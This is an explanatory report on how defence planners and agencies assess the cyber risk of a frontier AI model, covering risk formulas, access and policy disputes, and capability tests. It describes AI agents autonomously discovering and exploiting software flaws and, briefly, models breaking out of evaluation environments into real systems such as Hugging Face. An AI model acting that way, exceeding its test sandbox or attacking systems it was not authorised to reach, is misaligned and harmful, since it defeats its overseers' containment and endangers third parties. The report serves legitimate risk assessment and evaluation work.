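# How defence planners assess the cyber risk of a new AI model whose capabilities are uncertain

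## What planners have to judge, and why a new AI model makes it hard

A cyber risk assessment is a judgement of how likely attackers are to break into computer systems and how much damage they would do. Armed forces and intelligence services have long assessed foreign states and criminal groups in this way. Since early 2026 they have also had to assess commercial products. Several frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and neither their developers nor governments can say exactly how far this ability goes. Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and declined to put on general sale, brought the problem to governments' attention.

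### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A widely used formula, which appears in FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, training material of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, treats risk as a product:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat means the attackers and what they may attempt. For a deliberate attack, vulnerability usually means the chance that an attempt succeeds. IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* gives this measure, which comes from the Department of Homeland Security's list of risk terms. Consequence is the harm that a successful attack causes.

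In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart describe a threat by the adversary's capability (what it can do), intent (what it wants) and targeting (how closely it has focused on a particular victim). All three authors work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. MITRE's *Motivating Organizational Cyber Strategies* adds the timeframe over which the attacker is prepared to work.

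An invented example shows why the multiplication matters. A force expects two attempts a year on a logistics system, each with a one-in-ten chance of success and a cost of $5 million if it succeeds, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. If a new tool lets attackers try six times a year and doubles their chance of success, the expected loss rises to $6 million. The extra attempts alone would raise it to $3 million, and the higher chance of success alone would raise it to $2 million. The formula is a simplification, because threat and vulnerability are not independent. Attackers go where they see weakness, and a tool that finds software flaws affects both.

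Analysts usually have to infer an adversary's capability. They cannot watch a foreign service train its staff, so they look at how many skilled people it employs, how much money and time it commits, which tools investigators have recovered from its operations, and what those operations achieved. Rating schemes turn these signs into levels, and Bodeau and colleagues note that many adversaries show a mixture of levels. This method works fairly well because the signs change slowly. A team that can find unknown flaws in an operating system takes years to build, so a group that had no such team last year probably has none now.

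### How an attack runs, and where an AI agent comes in

An intrusion usually follows a sequence that practitioners call the attack lifecycle or kill chain. The attackers study the target, then get in through a stolen password, a deceptive email or a software flaw. Once inside, they secure a foothold, raise their privileges from ordinary user to administrator, and move from machine to machine until they reach what they came for. Finally, they copy data, disable or alter a system, or stay quiet and keep their access for later.

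Software flaws help attackers most with getting into a system and raising their privileges, and using a flaw takes two separate skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes discovering a vulnerability from developing an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner has not allowed. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares discovery to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploit development to making the pick that opens it.

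The most valuable flaw is a zero-day, one unknown to those who could fix it. In ChinaTalk's interview *Mythos and National Power*, Michael Sulmeyer, a former US Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy, described success in this field as a race that starts when the attackers learn of a flaw. The defenders have to identify it, fix it and spread the fix before the attackers reach their target.

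A language model on its own only produces text. Connecting it to tools, such as a command line, makes it an agent that can carry out a task in many steps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this. The researchers placed a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check, repeating this until it had demonstrated a flaw or given up. Many copies worked in parallel on different files. Another agent then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. The agents made nearly all their finds without human help after the opening request.

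Agents can help at other stages too. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that in 2019 and 2020 he had gone through the steps of an offensive operation, using a public talk by a senior hacker from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service. He concluded then that AI could in theory help at every step, and he regards Mythos Preview as strong confirmation. His tie to Anthropic makes him a less neutral witness, but an earlier incident also supports his view. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's AI agents against roughly 30 targets, and estimated that the AI had handled 80–90% of the tactical work.

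### Why the usual method fails on a new model

When a cyber capability sits in a general-purpose model, the signs that analysts rely on are missing or mean something different. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking abilities, which emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. An intelligence service looking for the specialist hiring and budget of a cyber programme would have found neither. The previous model was no guide to these abilities either. A month earlier, the company's researchers had judged Claude Opus 4.6 far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and its success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero. On one set of Firefox flaws, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

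A developer learns what its model can do by testing it, but the tests have limits. Mythos Preview scored so near the top of Anthropic's existing benchmarks that they no longer measured much, so Carlini and colleagues turned to hunting for zero-days in real software. Zero-days also have the advantage that the model cannot have memorised them from its training data. But a success shows only the minimum the model can do, and a failure does not establish a maximum. In one case the model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart on shared hardware, but could not turn it into a working exploit. The cause may have been the flaw, the model, or the instructions and computing time it had, and a planner cannot tell which from the result.

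Headcount and money also become much less useful for judging what an attacker can do. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Attackers who once needed a team can grow by buying more computing power, as Axios put it, and a criminal group could in principle acquire in a day capabilities that a state service spent a decade building. Unauthorised people can also gain access. By late April Anthropic was investigating a Bloomberg report that outsiders had reached the model by guessing its online location and using one person's access as a contractor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* adds that the group reportedly wanted to play with the model and had no interest in hacking.

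An attacker's expertise still matters. Security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that language models do best on software resembling their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux operating system. They expect Mythos Preview to do worst, out of the box, on industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded software. An attacker who knows such a field could supply what the model lacks. This matters greatly for defence because much military equipment runs on specialised or ageing code that no published test has covered, so planners have no published evidence of whether the model can attack it.

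Finally, what planners are assessing keeps changing. Epoch AI found that people arguing about Mythos Preview were referring to two different versions: an early internal checkpoint (a snapshot saved during development), which performed about as well on cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the much stronger version that partners received in April. Performance also depends on the surrounding tools. Some of Anthropic's researchers built software around the model that let it turn a flaw into an exploit without human intervention, and a user with different software would see a different level of skill. An estimate therefore applies only to one version in one set-up, and it can go out of date even if adversaries' staffing stays the same.

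### Mythos Preview, from leak to restricted release

The public learned of the model on 26 March 2026, when the magazine Fortune reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). In the draft, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out a plan to give defenders early access as a head start. The company blamed human error for the leak and confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers. In February OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "high capability" for cybersecurity, its first model to get that label.

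Three days after the leak, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was privately warning top US officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. In its own announcement, Anthropic says only that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials.

Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received the model to find and fix flaws in their own and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and promised a public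 report within 90 days. It did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview. Anthropic would release models of that class to ordinary users only once it had better safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company had worried most about the model's ability to both build the components of an attack and join them into a complete chain. A broader, three-tier access programme for security professionals has since replaced Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic moved into the top tier on 6 October 2026.

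Anthropic said in April that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of its three main examples was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, though Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The third was a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, which may matter more to a planner than any other figure in the announcement.

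Outsiders could check little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some, to prove later that it had found them. The figure of thousands relies on a sample of 198 reports, in which hired experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Schneier and Lie objected that this result leaves out the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, without which nobody can tell whether the published successes are typical. Their objection is fair but weaker for memory errors, which Anthropic concentrated on, because an automatic checker can confirm that the program misbehaves.

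Other sceptics questioned the size of the advance. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* cites a researcher's observation that the Firefox attack worked only with certain common protections switched off. The security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising flaws is easier than finding them unprompted, but the result suggests that many attackers could already find them. Epoch AI's review in June found a clear jump in exploit development and an uncertain one in discovery, where the surge in reported flaws may owe much to a surge in spending.

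The best-known attack came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, a Romanian report of his podcast interview, he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million. He granted that some safety worries were legitimate and said that very dangerous models would need to be released differently. OpenAI is Anthropic's chief rival, and it was itself keeping a cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public that same month. Altman's charge still has some force because, as IDM's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing* notes, OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, and that model now looks primitive.

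The charge of marketing mostly affects how much weight an assessor gives Anthropic's own figures, and does not affect what others found. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws it had found with the model's help, and its chief technology officer likened the model to an elite security engineer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found it more capable than its predecessors but unable to attack hardened networks reliably on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Anthropic may well have been marketing the model and also telling the truth about a large advance in one skill. By late April, while the argument continued, the White House had put its Office of the National Cyber Director in charge of a response and was drawing on the NSA's expertise.

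### The steps of the assessment

Planners assess such a model in roughly this order. They get access to it and arrange tests that its maker does not control. They run capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, and interpret the results. They estimate what the tests missed, since better elicitation (the prompts, tools, computing budget and expert effort used to bring out a model's full ability) might have shown more. They judge the uplift, which is how much better attackers of different skill and means would do with the model than with the best tools available without it. They express the risk as ranges. They revise the threat model, their written account of who might attack, with what abilities and aims, and by which routes. Then they choose what to do, usually before the uncertainty is resolved, and keep track of which conclusions the evidence supports.

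## Getting access to the model and arranging independent tests

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, so agencies that wanted to assess it had to negotiate with the company, borrow another agency's access, or work from published results. The terms of access also mattered, because a tester with an ordinary account sees much less of what the model can do than one who has the model without its safeguards.

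### The agencies that assess models

In the United States the NSA plays the largest part. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, described it to the Senate Armed Services Committee as a combat support agency, a key part of the intelligence community and the security overseer for vital national security systems. These roles let the NSA compare a model with the methods that American and foreign hackers already use, which commercial testers can do only in part. The agency also has a specialist AI Security Center. Rudd also leads the military's Cyber Command, whose operators can judge whether a technique that works in a laboratory would work against a defended network.

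The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has experience running secure tests of frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems. It is well placed to know what software these organisations run and how slowly they patch it. A planner needs both facts to turn a test result into an estimate of harm. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates the others.

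The United Kingdom relies more on a single body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the whole government. The NSA's British counterparts, the closest of which is the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre, have said that they have access to Mythos Preview through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The Ministry of Defence can add knowledge of what military systems run on and the consequences of losing them. This arrangement gives one team time to build skill and a working relationship with developers, but anything AISI's tests miss may also be missing from everyone else's assessments.

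### What each kind of access shows

A developer's own report is usually the first evidence. The developer knows the model best and can use the most computing power to test it, but also chooses what to test and what to publish. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests on the systems they care about. An intelligence service that has no agreement with the developer may have only this report and any results that a body such as AISI publishes.

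A restricted account lets testers set their own tasks while the model runs on the developer's servers. They learn what a customer, or someone with a stolen password, could do with it. Safeguards complicate the results, because a refusal and a failure both leave the task undone. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, nobody retries, and a model can complete each step 95% of the time. Without safeguards, it finishes the attack in about 60% of runs. If a filter blocks one request in ten, success at each step falls to 85.5% and the model finishes in about 21% of runs. A tester who sees only the 21% cannot tell a weak model from a strong one interrupted by a filter.

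When an agency tests a model through an account, the company can usually see its requests. An agency that submitted code from a foreign military system would therefore reveal what it had obtained and what interested it. The company can also change the model between tests.

Testing a model without its safeguards gives a better measure of its own ability. The developer can switch off external filters for a single account, but refusals learned in training are part of the model's parameters, and suppressing them usually takes a separate version. Results from that version matter if an attacker steals the model or finds a reliable way round its filters. Assessors learn little from them about how well the safeguards hold, which determines what most attackers will get from the model, so they need tests of both versions.

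Running a copy of the model on a classified network lets testers use secret material without exposing it. They can also keep one version fixed for as long as they need and connect it to a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attacks and defences, that imitates a real military system. However, the agency has to provide the hardware and cleared engineers, and its copy becomes outdated as the developer releases new versions. The developer's training also still shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do.

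Testers don't need to negotiate access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They can run the models on their own machines and retrain them to remove refusals, but so can anyone else from the day of release.

Testers have to contain the test, whatever access they have to the model. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models, all during evaluations (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026). They advise testers to give an agent the fewest permissions it needs, discard infrastructure after one use, and allow network traffic only to approved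 addresses through a monitored gateway. Testers should also expect agents to find and exploit any mistake in the set-up.

Strict containment may cause a test to understate the model's ability, because an agent without internet access cannot look up documentation or download a tool, both of which a real attacker's agent could do. The test report should record what the containment prevented.

### The supply-chain label and the NSA's exception

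The Pentagon already had an Anthropic model on classified networks when it fell out with the company. Early in 2026, they were renegotiating the contract for Claude for Government, and the Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Pentagon officials say that Anthropic presented 25 pages of restrictions, which months of talks reduced to two. Anthropic would not allow domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that such decisions belonged to government. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from defence contracts.

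Five weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the Pentagon had just cut itself off from the model it most needed to assess. "Panic set in," a former official told the Times. In April Axios reported, from two unnamed sources, that the NSA, which the Pentagon oversees, was using the model anyway. By May the department had admitted some use. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called Mythos a "national security moment" and said it was particularly useful for finding and patching flaws, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Today. He also said the department would keep removing Anthropic's other products.

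Officials later described the NSA's use of the model as "experimental". The agency uses it to test the US military's own defences and to search for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A recently departed official told the Times that ending this use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

Civilian agencies could still do business with Anthropic, but they did not automatically get access to Mythos. When they asked for it, the Office of Management and Budget replied that it was looking into the matter. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* explains that the Energy and Treasury departments had reason to want the model because they help protect the power grid and the financial system. That spring the NSA and CAISI had access but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war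 playbook*. CISA therefore had to advise hospitals and utilities about a model its staff could not try.

The guidance to military contractors was also confusing. In mid-July the Air Force told many of them to remove Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it told them to "stand by". A Pentagon official said the instruction to stand by was temporary and the ban was absolute.

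The courts have not settled the matter. Hegseth made the designation under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a judge in Northern California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) traces the difference between the rulings to motive. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic had meant no harm, but held that the statute before them required only a reasonable finding of risk. The dissenting judge thought it required malice.

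In that case, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. It dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory push updates. A model that refuses researchers may also refuse testers, so running a copy on the government's own machines does not guarantee an accurate measurement.

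The court was judging whether the military could safely depend on the model, whereas an assessor wants to know what the model would help anyone who had it to do. A government can refuse to depend on a supplier and still test its product. In practice, testing and dependence are hard to separate, because the NSA is both studying Mythos and using it to protect military networks. One of Axios' sources said the wider department was using it too.

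Seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, asked the appeals court on 20 October to reconsider. They cited Mythos as an example of what the government could lose because of the label, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before the formal determination, which they took as a sign that he had found his reasons afterwards. On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

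The uncertainty is a problem for assessors whoever wins. The NSA's testing depends on an exception that officials could withdraw, so the agency cannot count on access to the next version or plan tests of it.

### Classified networks and interchangeable models

Rudd announced a joint task force of Cyber Command and the NSA in an internal email in early May. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises Politico's report, says the task force will assess how to deploy commercial models safely on "high-side" systems, the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise. Anthropic's estimate that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months helps explain the hurry. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Plans to Adopt and Weaponize Latest Cyber-Capable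 AI Models* says Politico expected the Pentagon to explore using Mythos as well.

Cyber Command had already been building infrastructure that would let it switch models easily. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that operators might want "an open-source made-in-China model or something very boutique", that the command had to be ready for either, and that he was "zero percent concerned about politics". The command had dedicated AI funding for the first time in 2026. The wider department was also adding suppliers, and on 1 May it announced deals to use technology from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, on its networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026).

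Novotny aimed to serve operators, but the same infrastructure would suit assessors. They could give several models the same task on the same network and compare the results. They could also test the Chinese open-weight models that an adversary might well be using. Because performance depends on the surrounding tools, scores from a common set-up are useful for ranking models but less reliable for measuring what each could do at its best.

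A Pentagon official told the Times that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. That leaves very little time for a thorough capability evaluation, so most of the work would have to happen before release.

### Rules on testing before release

The Trump administration spent the spring arguing over whether to require such testing. An early draft of an executive order would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft made it voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days' access to a model, though some in the industry wanted 14 days. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

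He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable changes. The window had shrunk to 30 days, and the drafters of the testing rules must now also consult the Commerce Secretary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought that Sacks had only delayed the order, since "practically the same document was signed anyway".

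*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, CISA and others. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or permit.

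The window therefore closes when partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. Partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April, so under this rule the government could have expected to receive it no earlier than 8 March. CAISI, the civilian body with experience of testing frontier models, takes part only through the consultation with Commerce.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Companies met officials the next day and agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), though the White House announced no agreements. The thresholds and the list of trusted partners stayed secret, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

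The security argument for the secrecy is that adversaries would learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them. This argument applies much less to procedural rules, such as who qualifies as a partner and how the government protects a company's secrets. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden administration official, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

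In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. They have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they take no money from the developers. But they depend on the Pentagon for contracts, so they would be a weaker check on pressure from the department than on technical errors.

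According to the Times, the review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones. An executive whom officials had briefed said this made no sense because open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption is easier to defend on practical grounds, since a voluntary American process has little influence over Chinese developers. As a result, planners will often be unable to examine open models before their release, which cannot be reversed.

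The framework is also not entirely voluntary. In June the government put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework part of a de facto licensing system. The June controls support his view, because a company that declines a review knows that the government has other ways to stop a release.

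Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order contains no rules on testing and changes no statute, though it starts work on a proposed legal definition. CAISI has since become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name, and the NSA's centre is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. A commentary on RealClearDefense dates Executive Order 14432 to the same day and links both orders to later federal work on autonomous systems.

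A separate, voluntary accord that six technology companies signed that day matters more for testing. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors hired by a company can check its procedures, but a defence planner would still need tests on military systems.

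A December statement on cryptography gives some idea of how much of this work the public will see. The national cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA confirmed that American developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies had assessed the findings with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies did not name the affected systems, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

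### Allies and rivals

Foreign governments have less control over their access than American agencies do. The June restrictions barred all foreigners, including some of the engineers who developed the model, and the government lifted the restrictions two weeks later without public explanation. On its face, such a ban also covers testers in allied governments. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of Britain's assessment depends on, and other US allies, inside and outside NATO, would find it harder to build anything similar.

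Chinese planners can measure their own country's models directly, but to estimate how far those models trail American ones, they depend mainly on what American companies and foreign testers publish and what Chinese intelligence services can collect. US experts estimate that Chinese developers are perhaps six months behind. Evan Medeiros, a former US official, told the Times that Beijing seemed more willing to talk about AI than about nuclear arms or missile defence because it sees a gap in capability.

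## Testing what the model can do and reading the results

Testers with access to a model can run four kinds of capability evaluation. From least to most realistic, these are isolated hacking puzzles, searches for flaws in real software, multi-step attacks on a cyber range, and authorised attacks on networks that people use for work. More realistic tests come closer to what an enemy would do, but they cost more, testers can repeat them only a few times, and governments keep most of the results secret. Most published evidence therefore comes from puzzles, public software and simulated networks.

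### Isolated puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, testers build a small system with a deliberate weakness and hide a string of text, the flag, behind it. A model passes if it returns the right string, so a computer can score the results and testers can run many attempts. AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacks on websites, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws.

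Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute averaged about five attempts and allowed up to 50 million tokens for each. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and testers use the number of tokens to measure how much computing a model may use.

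After OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI published a new comparison on its expert-level tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Mythos Preview's score had changed by more than four points since April, through chance or some change in the test. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is smaller than that, so these figures don't give a planner good reason to rank one above the other. Both scored at least 16 points higher than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, and that difference is much more likely to be real.

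Puzzles are also becoming too easy to separate the strongest models. AISI's narrow suite has six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also found that models were close to the maximum score on puzzles. Once models pass every time, testers can't tell how much more they can do. Expert-level tasks can still measure some improvement, since Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of its attempts at them.

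A puzzle tests whether a model can exploit a flaw, but it leaves out most of the other steps in a real attack. The model knows there is a weakness it is meant to find, and it doesn't have to decide which machine to attack next. *CyScenarioBench*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. A test that hides these failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is, although Irregular draws the opposite conclusion, that task-only tests underestimate operational risk. Puzzles can still underestimate risk when a model that is poor at isolated exercises is good enough to help a skilled person.

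### Flaws in real software

Testers can instead give a model a program that people use and count the flaws it finds. The best-known results of this kind are the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox with Mythos Preview's help and the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

The Firefox figure is good evidence because the Mozilla engineers who judged the reports also had to fix the code. They had no reason to spend time on false reports, and fixes are harder to inflate than claims. However, the figure alone doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used, how many wrong reports the engineers discarded, how much Mozilla and Anthropic spent on the search, or how many flaws other tools would have found for the same money. Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due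 to hacking risks* (2026). Most of that count may reflect how hard people looked.

The OpenBSD flaw is a single find, but expert reviewers and automated tools missed it for 27 years in a system whose developers care about security more than most. That is reasonable evidence that the model can find flaws people miss. It is weaker evidence of how hard the flaw was to find, because nobody may have spent $20,000 searching that part of the code before.

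A flaw's effect matters as much as its age. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not control it, though a crash could be serious if the machine is a firewall. According to NDTV Profit's *Mythos Jitters*, the model also exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, after a single prompt. That flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs of their choice on the machine from elsewhere on the network. The FreeBSD result is more worrying for most military purposes.

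A low success rate also means something different in searches of real code than in puzzles. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a thousand runs would find it about 63% of the time, and three thousand about 95% of the time. The OpenBSD search cost less than $20 a run on average, so three thousand runs at that price would cost under $60,000. An intelligence service could easily afford that, even though a model that fails 999 times in 1,000 looks useless in a table of success rates. Repeated searching works only if the attacker can search in private, on a copy of the software, and can check with little effort whether a find is real.

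To judge what a particular model adds, testers would have to give several models the same code, budget and tools. Anthropic chose its showcase examples and did not publish a comparison of that kind across the whole search. In June more than 100 security specialists and executives asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's newer models. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponising exploits but "not uniquely good". Many of the signatories regularly use other models for security work, so they could compare them. However, they also wanted access to the models restored, and the argument that rivals could do the same work supported their request.

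Software tests leave out the victim's network. A flaw in Firefox matters less on a machine where other protections contain the damage than on a server that nobody updates. Finding and exploiting a flaw is also only part of an intrusion, and testing the rest requires a network.

### Attacks on a simulated network

At the start of 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. In the underlying research, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a long attack on a simulated network, though not reliably.

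AISI calls this cyber range "The Last Ones". It imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections, and the agent starts inside it without any passwords, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent has to copy the contents of a protected database. To reach it, the agent has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer a program. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

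*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent as a standard design that alternates between reasoning and acting, with access to Kali Linux, a common collection of security tools, and some extra software. It groups the 32 steps into nine milestones so that testers can give credit for partial progress. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the software condenses the earlier record as the attempt goes on.

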